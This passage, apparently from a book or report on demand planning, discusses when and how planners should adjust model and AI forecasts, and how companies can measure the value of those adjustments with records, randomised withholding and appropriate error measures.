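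She should adjust only the two-week forecast if all she knows about is the late delivery, and only the other one if all she knows about is the promotion. This could explain both the retail and earnings results. A retailer's plans for the next quarter are still useful for forecasting thirteen weeks ahead, while an analyst's news about a company's current orders will matter little in three years.

The model may also later get information that only the planner has now. The new buyer's preference, for example, will gradually appear in the order history, and a retrained model will learn it. The planner should therefore ask whether the model will have the information before anyone has to act on the forecast. If the factory doesn't fix its schedule until next Tuesday, she can add the promotion to the data first and have the model estimate its effect, but if the factory fixes its schedule today,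 she has to adjust the forecast herself.

She won't know in advance how far ahead her information stays useful, but her company can estimate this from old forecasts. It can group her past changes by the reason she gave for them and calculate how much each group reduced the error at two weeks and at thirteen. Changes she made because of late deliveries might cut the error by 4 cases at two weeks and raise it by 1 at thirteen, so she would keep making them at two weeks but not at thirteen. The company should repeat the calculation whenever it replaces the model.

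## Choosing how people intervene

Suppose the planner knows about a promotion in week thirteen that the model's forecast of 140 cases doesn't account for. Revilla and colleagues varied how many steps of a forecasting process people could change. The planner's company also has to decide what form a change should take, and it could use her knowledge in four ways.

| Procedure | What the planner does | What sets the final forecast |
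|---|---|---|
| Override | Sees the model's forecast and changes it | Her number |
| Combination | Makes her own forecast before seeing the model's | A formula that weights both |
| Human input | Gives the model information it lacks | The model's calculation |
| Selected cases | Forecasts only the products that a rule sends her | Her number for those, the model's for the rest |

The same knowledge can improve a forecast a lot under one procedure and hardly at all under another. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) compared several ways of adding human judgement to a demand model and concluded that the benefit depends on the method.

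### Overriding the model's output

An override needs the least preparation. A planner reviews the model's forecast, and if she changes it, the company uses her number. She can react to something she heard that morning, so overrides suit short horizons and unusual events that nobody has time to add to the data.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies (a retailer and makers of pharmaceuticals, food and cleaning products). In three of the four, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Increases were much less likely to help than cuts, and more of them went in the wrong direction.

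The 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues, an earlier version of the study, gives the errors before and after the changes. All the forecasts were for one period ahead, a month for the manufacturers and a week for the retailer.

| Change | Number | Mean percentage error, before → after | Median percentage error, before → after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 4,013 | 29.1 → 39.6 | 20.2 → 17.6 | 34% |
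| Manufacturers, cuts | 3,392 | 46.9 → 26.6 | 20.7 → 15.7 | 28% |
| Retailer, increases | 3,049 | 32.1 → 64.9 | 21.2 → 43.2 | 51% |
| Retailer, cuts | 2,409 | 40.9 → 28.5 | 25.0 → 20.9 | 21% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean error rose. This suggests that many of the increases were reasonable and a minority were far too large.

Cuts score better than increases partly because percentage errors favour low forecasts. Measuring the share of changes made in the wrong direction avoids this flaw. At the manufacturers, 34 per cent of increases and 28 per cent of cuts were in the wrong direction, so their planners were probably somewhat too optimistic, but less so than the mean errors imply.

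The retailer's increases look bad for a different reason. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that its forecasters often estimated how much stock would prevent a shortage and called that a forecast. Someone who expected to sell 500 units might enter 550 to be safe. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, studied this habit in an experiment with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants were especially likely to forecast too much when a product was on promotion and the company had a high target for avoiding shortages. A company can reduce the problem by asking the planner for the most likely demand and calculating the extra stock separately.

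Fildes and Goodwin report that changes at the three manufacturers reduced the mean percentage error by 3.6 points on average, and that a ban on increases would have raised the gain to over 20 points. But the 3.6 is the average over all 7,405 changed forecasts in the table, while a gain of 20 points matches the 3,392 cuts alone. If the manufacturers had kept the cuts and dropped the increases, the average gain over all 7,405 would have been about 9 points. A ban would also have removed the good increases, including those for real promotions.

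The size of a change is a better guide to its value than whether it is an increase or a cut, because people usually want good evidence before they make a large one. At the manufacturers, 74 per cent of the larger increases moved the forecast in the right direction, compared with 55 per cent of the smaller ones. For cuts, the figures were 79 and 63 per cent. But if a company forbids small changes, a planner who wants to add 5 per cent may add 10 instead. Requiring a specific reason for each change discourages needless small changes without encouraging planners to make them larger.

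### Overrides of AI forecasts

Those companies used simple statistical methods, so their planners may have had more to correct than planners do now. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines changes to AI forecasts at a large European grocery retailer, using 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day.

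On average, planners' changes did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common but often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an article from KLU, where two of the researchers worked, planners changed roughly 1.5 million forecasts, about 5 per cent of the total, and only half of the changes helped. Planners often adjusted for weather or discounts that the AI had already taken into account. When they knew about something the AI had no data on, such as a local event or a competitor's actions, their chance of improving the forecast could exceed 70 per cent.

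The later pooled analysis by Fildes and colleagues supports the findings on direction, but it found only weak evidence for the usual justification for overrides, that planners make effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacks. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value. Results also differed greatly between data sets. Fahimnia and colleagues report figures for improved accuracy ranging from 16.5 to 84.4 per cent, apparently the share of products that improved.

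People may also react more strongly to an AI's mistakes than to the same mistakes from an older system. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI one. Planners made larger changes when the AI performed poorly and smaller ones as it improved, so they seem to have noticed real improvements. A company that has just introduced an AI system should still expect some excessive overrides when the system first performs poorly.

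Almost all of this evidence concerns short horizons. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Van den Broeke and others in which planners' overrides became larger and more positive as the sale approached but did not consistently improve accuracy. At long horizons, a company has time for a fuller review like Google's, which required an explanation for any large gap between people's forecasts and the statistical ones.

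Such reviews are time-consuming. Fildes and Goodwin found that the pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. If those meetings covered the 213 products in the study, each product took about 23 minutes a month. None of the four companies effectively recorded the reasons for its changes, so they could not easily tell which reviews were worth the time.

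### Combining independent forecasts by formula

Under this procedure, the planner forecasts week thirteen before she sees the model's number. The company corrects her forecast for past bias and applies the Bates–Granger weight, which was 0.39 in the earlier example.

Combination suits products the planner usually knows something useful about, such as a new shampoo that resembles several she has launched before. It also suits long horizons, because the formula gives less weight to people whose long-range forecasts are noisy, and averaging several people's forecasts cancels some of the noise.

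It works badly for knowledge that matters only occasionally, because a single weight is too low for the weeks when she has private information and too high for the rest. If she correctly expects the promotion to raise orders from 140 to 180, the usual weight of 0.39 produces a forecast of only 156.

People may make the same mistake when they override a model. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. If the planner does this, telling her to rely more on the model would make her predictions worse in promotion weeks, and telling her to rely less on it would make them worse in all other weeks. She should first ask whether she has information the model lacks.

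A simple average of several people's forecasts gives too much weight to information they all share and too little to what only one of them knows (Palley and Satopää, 2023). Suppose five planners have all heard that a competitor is short of stock, which should add 20 cases to the model's forecast. One of them also knows about a promotion that should add another 40. Four planners add 20 cases and the fifth adds 60, so the average increase is 28 cases when it should be 60. The average is too low because it includes only a fifth of the promotion's effect.

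Combination also takes a lot of time, because people have to forecast every product, including those they know nothing special about. At the retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied, four forecasters were responsible for over 26,000 forecasts a week. Spending one minute on each would take 433 hours, or 108 hours per person a week. A company can reasonably ask for independent forecasts of 50 important products each quarter, but not of every product every week.

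### Giving the model human information

The planner can enter the promotion's date, discount and advertising instead of producing a number for the whole forecast. The model then estimates the promotion's effect from earlier promotions.

Marking past promotions in the data also improves the model's forecasts for ordinary weeks. Suppose the shop ordered 100, 100, 140 and 100 cases over four weeks, and the third week had a promotion that nobody recorded. A model that forecasts the average predicts 110. If the planner adds 40 cases for the next promotion, she gets 150, which is 10 too many, and the forecasts for ordinary weeks are also 10 too high. Once she marks the third week as a promotion, the model can estimate normal orders at 100 and the promotion's effect at 40. It then forecasts 140 for the next promotion and 100 for other weeks.

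The procedure suits cases where the model lacks information about recurring events that people know about well in advance, so it is often the best choice for a thirteen-week forecast. Entering a promotion takes a few minutes, and every product in it can use the same entry. Most of the work comes earlier, when someone has to add a field for the information and record past events.

It fails when the model has too few examples. Suppose all promotions have the same true effect, but ordinary variation gives the measured effect of each one a typical error of 20 cases. The average of *n* past promotions then has a typical error of 20/√n. If the planner can estimate the effect to within 10 cases, the model needs four past promotions to match her and sixteen to halve her error. With fewer than four, the company should use her estimate.

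A request for a person's estimate should cover only what the model doesn't use, as *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends. The algorithm can then take the answer as an input. Even people who forecast less accurately than the algorithm can be useful in this way.

The reason is that a full forecast contains two kinds of noise. Let *p* be the effect of what only the planner knows, *n* her error in judging that effect, and *v* her error in judging what the sales history implies:

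her own forecast − model's forecast = p + v + n

her answer about private information = p + n

When she makes a full forecast, she has to interpret the sales history herself, which the model usually does more consistently. The narrower question removes *v*. Suppose the typical sizes are 12 cases for *p*, 12 for *v* and 6 for *n*, and neither she nor the model can foresee another 8. If the errors are unrelated, the combination formula gives these results:

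| What the company uses | Weight on the planner's answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0 | 14.4 |
| The model and her own full forecast | 0.44 | 12.0 |
| The model and her answer about private information | 0.80 | 9.6 |

The narrower question therefore doubles the benefit, from 2.4 cases to 4.8, even though she knows nothing more. There is no gain if *v* is zero, because she then reads the sales history as consistently as the model and her answers to both questions are equally useful. The gain is also small if most of her noise comes from misjudging the promotion itself.

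She can answer the question well only if she knows which inputs the model already uses. The grocery planners who compensated for weather and discounts would probably have reported both as private information. The question should therefore come with a list of those inputs, such as "already includes: school holidays, price cuts, temperature".

Brau and colleagues go further with *human-guided learning*, in which human judgement helps to train the model. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts a linear weighting of people's judgements and the model's predictions. A rule simpler than theirs shows the idea. The company starts by giving half weight to the planner's estimates of promotion effects. She estimates 40 cases and the true effect is 32, so a weight of 0.8 would have been right. The company moves a quarter of the way there, from 0.5 to 0.575. For the next promotion she estimates 20 and the effect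 is 6, which implies a weight of 0.3, so the weight falls to about 0.51. Over many promotions, it settles near the weight that would have been right on average.

Brau and colleagues found this approach more accurate than four established methods: overriding the model, correcting people's forecasts statistically, combining forecasts, and using judgement as an ordinary model input. It performed about as well as a fifth method, integrative judgement learning, and better in some circumstances. These results are good evidence for letting a model learn how to use judgement, but the ranking doesn't show how large the gain is. A company with four promotions a year also has very little data for such a model to learn from.

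Adding information to the model can also help when people make the final forecast. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by De Baets and Harvey in which participants forecast sales affected by occasional promotions. When participants saw statistical forecasts that fully included the promotions' effects, their bias almost disappeared and their random error fell by 20 per cent.

### Sending only selected cases to people

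The planner could ignore most products and spend her time on a few. Computer scientists call this *deferral*, because the model defers to a person on some cases. The simplest version works like this:

1. The model makes a forecast and states how uncertain it is, for example by giving its expected error.
2. The company chooses a threshold, perhaps so that the number of cases above it matches the time people have.
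3. If the stated uncertainty is below the threshold, the model's forecast goes out unchanged.
4. If it is above the threshold, a person makes the forecast and the company uses hers.

It seems sensible to ask for help when the model is unsure, but the person may be even less accurate on those cases. Suppose the company has 100 products of three kinds, with these average errors in cases:

| Products | Number | Model's stated error | Model's actual error | Planner's error |
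|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 80 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Highly random demand | 15 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Promotion missing from the data | 5 | 10 | 40 | 12 |

With a threshold of 20, the planner receives the 15 products with highly random demand. She can't predict their demand any better than the model can, and her adjustments add noise. She doesn't receive the five promoted products, where she could cut the error from 40 to 12. The model has no information about the promotions, so its stated uncertainty for those products is as low as for the steady ones.

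| Who forecasts what | Average error over 100 products | Products the planner reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Model forecasts everything | 14.5 | 0 |
| Planner forecasts everything | 17.2 | 100 |
| Planner forecasts products above the threshold | 15.4 | 15 |
| Planner forecasts products where her expected error is lower | 13.1 | 5 |

The threshold rule does worse than never asking her, and it would also work badly across horizons. If the model's expected error for a typical product is 10 cases at two weeks and 25 cases at thirteen weeks, a single threshold of 20 cases sends her every thirteen-week forecast and no two-week forecasts, regardless of what she knows about either.

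A better rule compares the two forecasters' expected errors on the same case and takes account of the cost of her time:

send the case to a person if (model's expected error − person's expected error) × cost per unit of error > cost of the review

In the discussion of Google, a half-hour review costs £20, and each case of error costs £2 at two weeks and £12 at thirteen. The planner should therefore review a two-week forecast only if she expects to reduce the error by more than 10 cases, but at thirteen weeks a reduction of 2 cases is enough. The five promotions are worth reviewing at both horizons, because her advantage of 28 cases saves £56 at two weeks and £336 at thirteen. The random products are not worth reviewing at either horizon, because her changes would increase the error.

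To estimate the expected errors, the company needs forecasts from both the planner and the model for each kind of product. It can group these forecasts by product age, horizon and reason, much as it grouped her past changes. It must also ask her to forecast some products that the rule wouldn't send her, or it won't learn how well she forecasts them. The groups should be broad at first, since five past promotions are too few for a precise estimate.

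Finding the right cases is hardest when the model can't detect that it lacks information. The company can compare a calendar of promotions and local events with the model's inputs, and send the planner every product with an event missing from those inputs. She also needs a way to flag cases herself. McKinley and colleagues similarly advise in their 2026 article that people should step in only when they know of a special event missing from the system's data, such as a strike at a supplier or a competitor's shortage.

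Deferral can save far more time than the other procedures. At half an hour a product, reviewing everything in this example would take 50 hours, while reviewing only the five promotions would take two and a half. Handing whole cases to a person also avoids the problem that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, who struggled to combine an AI's prediction with their own opinion. But a company that uses the planner's forecast alone loses whatever the model got right. In the promotion cases, it would usually do better to keep the model's forecast and add the planner's estimate of the promotion's effect.

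### Screening the changes people propose

A company can also let people propose any change and accept only the promising ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested this at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for each product at 15 possible discounts, then chooses one for each country every week. Category managers can lower the algorithm's price. They did so for about 7 per cent of daily prices, which brought in about 15 per cent of revenue.

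The managers knew about fashion trends that are hard to record as data. But they always set the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one in each.

In the first experiment, the researchers blocked managers' changes for a random selection of products. To limit the risk to the business, they included only changes that were likely to do badly. They used the company's software to predict the profit margin under the manager's price and under the algorithm's, ranked the changes by the difference, and kept the half that looked worst for the manager. That left 32,897 products in 12 countries. The managers did not know about the experiment, which lasted 15 days.

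Blocking these changes raised prices by roughly a third. Sales fell by 65 per cent and revenue by 60 per cent, but profit rose by 237 per cent. The profit increase is so large partly because profit started low. When the researchers split the sample in half by predicted quality, the products in one half were losing money on average under the managers' prices.

The experiment left out the half of managers' price changes that Zalando expected to do best, so the result does not show that such changes are usually harmful. The second experiment was much closer to a fair test because the researchers blocked every change in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. It covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days.

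| Changes blocked | Effect of blocking on profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half only | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all changes | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking all of the managers' price changes had no clear effect on profit for the products they had repriced, because good and bad changes offset each other. Blocking the higher-ranked half of the changes reduced profit by about a third. A company that removed its managers' access on the basis of the first experiment would have lost the gains from those higher-ranked changes.

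The third row covers the same part of the ranking as the first, yet the effect is far smaller. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small to detect the benefit, but even the top of the interval is only 30 per cent. Percentage changes from a very low profit are hard to compare. The managers' discounts were also deeper in the first experiment, since blocking them raised prices by about twice as much. The evidence that the ranking separates good changes from bad ones is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular gain from using it.

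The experiments were also short for a business that sells seasonal clothes. Managers sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock. If blocking a discount leaves more coats unsold in March, the higher margins over two weeks may overstate the benefit of blocking it.

Zalando limits how far its algorithm can move a price in one week, to prevent expensive mistakes when forecasts are uncertain. Managers can go beyond these limits, so the company's own software could rate a manager's price above the one the algorithm had chosen. Huelden and colleagues believe that managers' most valuable changes are those that the software's predictions support but the limits would have prevented.

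A demand planner's company can't copy this ranking directly. A price is a decision, so the software can predict the profit from any price a manager proposes. But a forecast is already the model's best estimate of demand, so almost any change to it will seem less accurate when judged by the model. If the planner raises a forecast from 140 to 180 because of an unrecorded promotion, the company can't use the model to confirm that she is right.

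The company has to judge her proposal by how similar changes turned out in the past. Khosrowabadi and colleagues did something like this with the grocery data, using a random forest to find which features of products and changes best predicted whether a change would help, then a decision tree to find combinations of those features. A company could use such a tree to accept changes with, say, at least a 70 per cent chance of helping and return the others with a request for a reason. The company should also estimate how much each change would help or harm, because a few large mistakes can outweigh many small improvements.

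A person can also do the screening. A planner accepts or revises an AI's forecast, and a supervisor then chooses between the two versions. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) ran two experiments on this arrangement in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*. The supervisor has to spend time on every revision, and may be no better than the planner at telling which forecast is right. The arrangement makes most sense for a few expensive decisions, such as a factory's production plan.

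For week thirteen, the planner should enter the promotion in the data if the model was trained on enough earlier promotions. Otherwise, the company should ask her only for the promotion's effect and add most of her estimate to the forecast of 140 cases. She can override the two-week forecast of 110 cases when she can name a recent event that the model doesn't account for, because there may be no time for anything else.

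## Testing the rule and revising it

The rule for the planner's shampoo forecasts relies on other companies' results and on guesses about how noisy her judgement is. Her company can check the rule against its own orders, provided it starts keeping the right records before it issues the first forecast.

### Keeping the record

Some forecasting systems save only the latest version of a forecast. IBF (2014), a professional body for forecasters, describes a process whose first two steps have errors of 40 and 38 per cent. A consensus meeting then raises the error to 39 per cent, and executives raise it to 42. A company that saved only the final forecast would not know that the second step's forecast was more accurate.

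The company needs one record for every forecast the planner reviews, including those she leaves alone:

| What to save | Example |
|---|---|
| Product, week and date of the forecast | Shampoo, orders for week 13, forecast in week 0 |
| Model's forecast and version | 140 cases, version 7 |
| Planner's change | +40 cases |
| Reason and evidence | Promotion missing from the data, email from the shop |
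| Group | Missing information, thirteen weeks |
| Forecast the company used | Planner's |
| Time spent | 5 minutes |
| Actual orders | 172 cases |
| In stock all week? | Yes |

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists undocumented changes among the known problems with manual adjustment, and proposes that AI agents revise forecasts only through a limited set of actions backed by evidence. A company can require the same of people. The planner should record her reason for a change before the orders come in, because people tend to believe afterwards that their forecasts were more accurate than they were, which *Human judgment* calls hindsight bias.

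Each group combines one of four sources of uncertainty with one of two horizons, which makes eight groups. The company should define these groups before it looks at any results.

The organization can then compare the model's and the planner's forecasts of the same items. Comparing the items she changed with those she left alone would be misleading, because she chose which to change. Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters at a food manufacturer adjusted 91 per cent of their forecasts, while those at a retailer adjusted only about 8 per cent. If the retailer's forecasters chose the items that were hardest to forecast, the adjusted forecasts could still have larger errors than the rest, even if every change improved accuracy.

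### Withholding some changes at random

Saving both forecasts is enough to compare their accuracy if the outcome doesn't depend on which one the company used. But orders and sales often do depend on it, because the forecast determines how much stock there is to sell. The company also sees profit only for the forecast it used. To deal with both problems, it can withhold some of the planner's changes:

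1. The planner enters her change and her reason as usual.
2. The software draws a random number and, in one case out of five, sends out the model's original forecast instead.
3. The planner doesn't find out which changes the company used until the orders are in.
4. The company compares sales, leftover stock and profit for the two sets of items.

It can exempt changes that would be too expensive to lose, such as a cut after a customer cancels a large order, but it has to do so before the draw. The result then applies only to the other changes, just as Zalando's first pricing experiment covered only the managers' changes that looked worst.

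The draw can also affect how people work. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses a model of judges' decisions to show that researchers can underestimate an effect because of how they assign cases to judges, even when the treated cases are the same. A planner who knows that the company ignores half of her changes may take less care over them, or exaggerate them. Withholding the same small share of every planner's changes should limit this.

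### A worked example

Gilliland compares measuring forecast value added to a regulator's testing of a new drug, and notes that the result may be inconclusive. The invented example below shows how easily that can happen.

A company has 200 items in one group. Human review cuts their mean absolute error from 50 units to 46. For each item, the company subtracts the error after review from the model's error. These paired differences average 4 units, with a standard deviation of 30, because review helps some items a lot and harms others. The standard error, which measures how far chance might move the average, is

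30 / √200 = 2.1 units

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from −0.2 to 8.2 units. It just includes zero, so the company can't be confident that review helps.

The test was too small. *Power* is the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 4 units, the company needs

((1.96 + 0.84) × 30 / 4)² = 441 independent items

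With 200 items, a useful review process would have only about a 47 per cent chance of passing this test.

The company also has to decide whether the gain is worth the time. Suppose each unit of error costs $2, and a planner paid $60 an hour takes five minutes to review an item. Reviewing 200 items takes 16.7 hours. On a second group of 200 items, the same review reduces the error by only one unit.

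| Per forecasting cycle | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mean absolute error | 4 units | 1 unit |
| Value of the reduction | $1,600 | $400 |
| Cost of review | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Net gain | $600 | −$600 |

Review pays for itself only if it reduces the average error by more than 2.5 units. If the true gain is 4 units, the company would need about 3,100 items to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gain exceeds that threshold. It doesn't need that much certainty for a decision it can reverse next month, so it can reasonably keep reviewing the first group while it collects more results. In the second group, detecting a gain of one unit would take about 7,100 items, and there is little point in doing so because a gain that small wouldn't cover the cost of review. The company should stop the full review there or find a quicker one, which would break even at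 two minutes an item.

The flat cost of $2 is a simplification. If errors on some items cost much more than errors on others, as in the merchant experiments, the company should multiply each item's error by its own cost before averaging.

Comparing withheld changes with the rest requires many more items, because the company no longer compares each item with itself. If the standard deviation of absolute errors across items is 60 units, comparing 100 items that got the planner's forecast with 100 that got the model's gives a standard error of 8.5 units instead of 2.1. The company should therefore use the paired forecasts to measure accuracy wherever it can, and the withheld changes to measure effects on sales and profit.

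### Related items

The figure of 441 assumes that the items are independent. Products aren't independent if they share promotions or a planner, as they did in the Chinese retail experiment.

Suppose the 200 items fall into ten categories of 20, and gains within a category have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. The 200 items then provide about as much evidence as 69 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −3 and 11 units. The company would need about 1,280 such items instead of 441.

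A simple remedy is to average the gain within each category and analyse the ten averages. If one planner handles several categories, the company should average by planner instead. Medical researchers have the same problem when a few doctors treat many patients. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, analysed 5,013 examinations by only 13 doctors, so they used a statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors.

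### Groups that look good by luck

A company that lets people intervene in whichever of its 20 groups shows the largest gain may be responding to chance. If each group had 200 items and review made no real difference in any of them, chance would still give the best group an average gain of about 4 units, the same as in the worked example.

The company can avoid this by using one cycle to choose promising groups and the next to test them. If it can't wait, it should move each group's result towards the average of all the groups. Suppose the true gains average 1 unit and vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2. With a standard error of 2.1, a group that shows a gain of 4 has an expected true gain of

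1 + (2² / (2² + 2.1²)) × (4 − 1) = 2.4 units

That is slightly below the 2.5 units at which review pays for itself.

### Percentage errors and low sales

The choice of error measure can determine whether people seem to improve or worsen forecasts. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) studied monthly forecasts for 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods, one of the companies in the earlier study of more than 60,000 forecasts. Experts had changed 4,779 of the model's forecasts.

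| Measure | Model | After experts' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Average relative error (model = 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The first measure suggests that the experts made the forecasts less accurate, and the third that they reduced the error by 10 per cent. Low sales cause most of this difference. Suppose an expert twice raises a forecast from 100 units to 150, and demand is 150 the first time and 50 the second. The first change removes 50 units of error and the second adds 50, so the total error in units stays the same. But the first change lowers the percentage error by 33 points, while the second raises it by 100.

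In these data, raising a forecast tended to do the most damage when demand turned out low, so percentage errors exaggerated the harm. The mean percentage error of the raised forecasts went from 39 to 62 per cent, but by the third measure raising them reduced the error by 4 per cent. Cutting forecasts reduced the error by 29 per cent on that same measure. The experts were still better at cutting forecasts than at raising them, but the case for banning increases is much weaker than it appears from the percentage errors.

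Davydenko and Fildes recommend the third measure. For each product, the company divides the mean absolute error of the changed forecasts by that of the model's original forecasts. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios, giving more weight to products with more forecasts. If changes halve the error for one product and double it for another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the changes look harmful, but their geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, which means no overall change. The measure can be unreliable for products with four or fewer forecasts. It also doesn't account for what each error costs, so a company deciding whether to pay for review still needs to measure errors in units or money.

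### Long horizons

At a thirteen-week horizon, the planner gets only four separate results a year for each product. A company with 441 unrelated products could in principle finish a test in one quarter, but that quarter might be as unusual as the single week covered by the Chinese retail results.

The company should therefore start saving long forecasts immediately and combine results from several quarters. It can rerun a model on old data later, if it guards against look-ahead bias, but it can't find out what the planner would have forecast last June, before she knew what happened in September.

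The model's later forecasts can give an early indication of whether a planner's estimate was better than the model's. Suppose the model predicts 140 cases for week thirteen and the planner predicts 170. Nine weeks later, with the added data, the model predicts 165 for the same week. This is some evidence that she was right, unless someone has entered her estimate in the model's data. The actual orders should replace this indication when they arrive, since she and the model could both be wrong.

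### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose the model forecasts 140 cases and the planner cuts this to 100. The company stocks 100 and sells all of them, although customers wanted 140. Judged against sales, her forecast was perfect and the model's was 40 cases too high. If she had raised the forecast to 170 instead, the company would have sold 140 and her mistake would have been obvious. A company that treats sales as demand will therefore overrate cuts, which may partly explain why cuts did well in earlier studies.

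*Performative Prediction* (2023) uses the term *performativity* for a prediction's influence on the outcome it predicts. This influence can make a useful forecast look wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of students who receive extra help because a model predicts that they won't graduate. If the help works, the prediction turns out false. In medicine, a prediction can instead help cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who a model predicts will do badly, those patients may do badly because they weren't treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still predict well after doctors start using it.

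In retail, the error can reinforce itself. *Tobit Exponential Smoothing* (2024) describes a simulated stock system in which one low forecast led to low stock and lost sales. A standard model treated the lost sales as low demand, so its next forecast was also low, and its forecasts never recovered. People make a similar mistake. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines orders for perishable goods at a European supermarket chain, where staff could change the quantities that software proposed. Staff ordered less than the proposed quantity in 21 per cent of cases when the product had recently run out, compared with 15 per cent when it had not. These cuts made another shortage more likely. Simulations suggested that blocking them would reduce shortages with little extra stock, though the chain did not try this in its shops.

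The company's first defence is to record whether stock was available. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, requires separate labels for a true zero, a closed outlet, incomplete data and a shortage. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset of fresh-food sales, comes with an evaluation method that scores forecasts only in periods without shortages. This method avoids treating lost sales as low demand, but it leaves out many of the busiest weeks. If weekly demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120 cases and the company always stocks 100, only the weeks with demand of 80 are counted, so a forecast of 80 gets a perfect score.

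When stock runs out, demand may have been higher than sales, so the planner can also estimate what it was. Tong, Feiler and Larrick (2018) developed a technique in which people write down their own estimate of demand after every period. This helps correct their later expectations, but the company shouldn't use the estimates to score the people who made them.

Withholding the planner's changes at random is the strongest remedy, because the company can then compare sales, shortages and leftover stock with and without them. This comparison can still be biased when products share a warehouse. If her changes raise stock on some products, they may leave less room for the products whose changes the company withheld. Those products then run short, which makes her changes look better than they are. The company could instead switch all products between the planner's and the model's forecasts from week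 to week, but stock left over from one week would affect the next.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, analysed both designs for two forecasting methods sharing a full warehouse. When one method forecasts higher on average, randomising by product tends to overstate the benefit of the better method, and switching by period tends to understate it. Randomising over products and periods together reduces the bias compared with randomising by product alone. When the methods differ mainly in their estimates of how uncertain demand is, randomising by product works better. The proofs assume that new stock arrives immediately, so the size of the bias will differ in practice. A company with spare warehouse space can randomise by product.

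### When to test again

A test measures what one group of people added to one model under particular conditions. The company should repeat it when the people, the model or the conditions change.

Models can improve quickly, as the hurricane forecasts showed. After an upgrade, the company can run the new model on past dates and check whether the planner's old changes still correct its errors. If she used to add 40 cases for promotions and the new model already predicts them, she no longer has that reason to override it. She may also behave differently with the new model, so the company needs to collect new results as well. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the recruiter experiment mentioned earlier, tested a theory that a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions because people make less effort.

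When the company adds a new data source, it should run a narrower test. For example, if it gives the model the shop's promotion calendar, planners' overrides for promotions may now count the same event twice, so the company should retest those before the overrides for late deliveries.

An old planner's results are a poor guide to how well a new planner will do. The company can start with the average for its planners and withhold more changes until it has enough results. It should also recheck any correction for bias after the first few months, since the new planner's biases may change with experience.

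After a disruption such as a lockdown or a new competitor, the company should analyse the new results separately. Combining them with two years of older results would hide any change for months.

Even without such a change, the company can keep withholding one change in twenty as a check. In the first group of the worked example, that would affect at most ten items per cycle and cost about $80 in lost accuracy.

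If the planner's result is bad and most of her errors run in the same direction, the company should try correcting her forecasts for that bias and test again before it removes her access. Fildes and colleagues found that correcting adjusted forecasts for bias improved them.

### Keeping the planner's skill

A rule that rarely calls for a planner to intervene may make her worse at it. The company would then find that her changes no longer help.

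The clearest recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Changes in the patients or the workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall. Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

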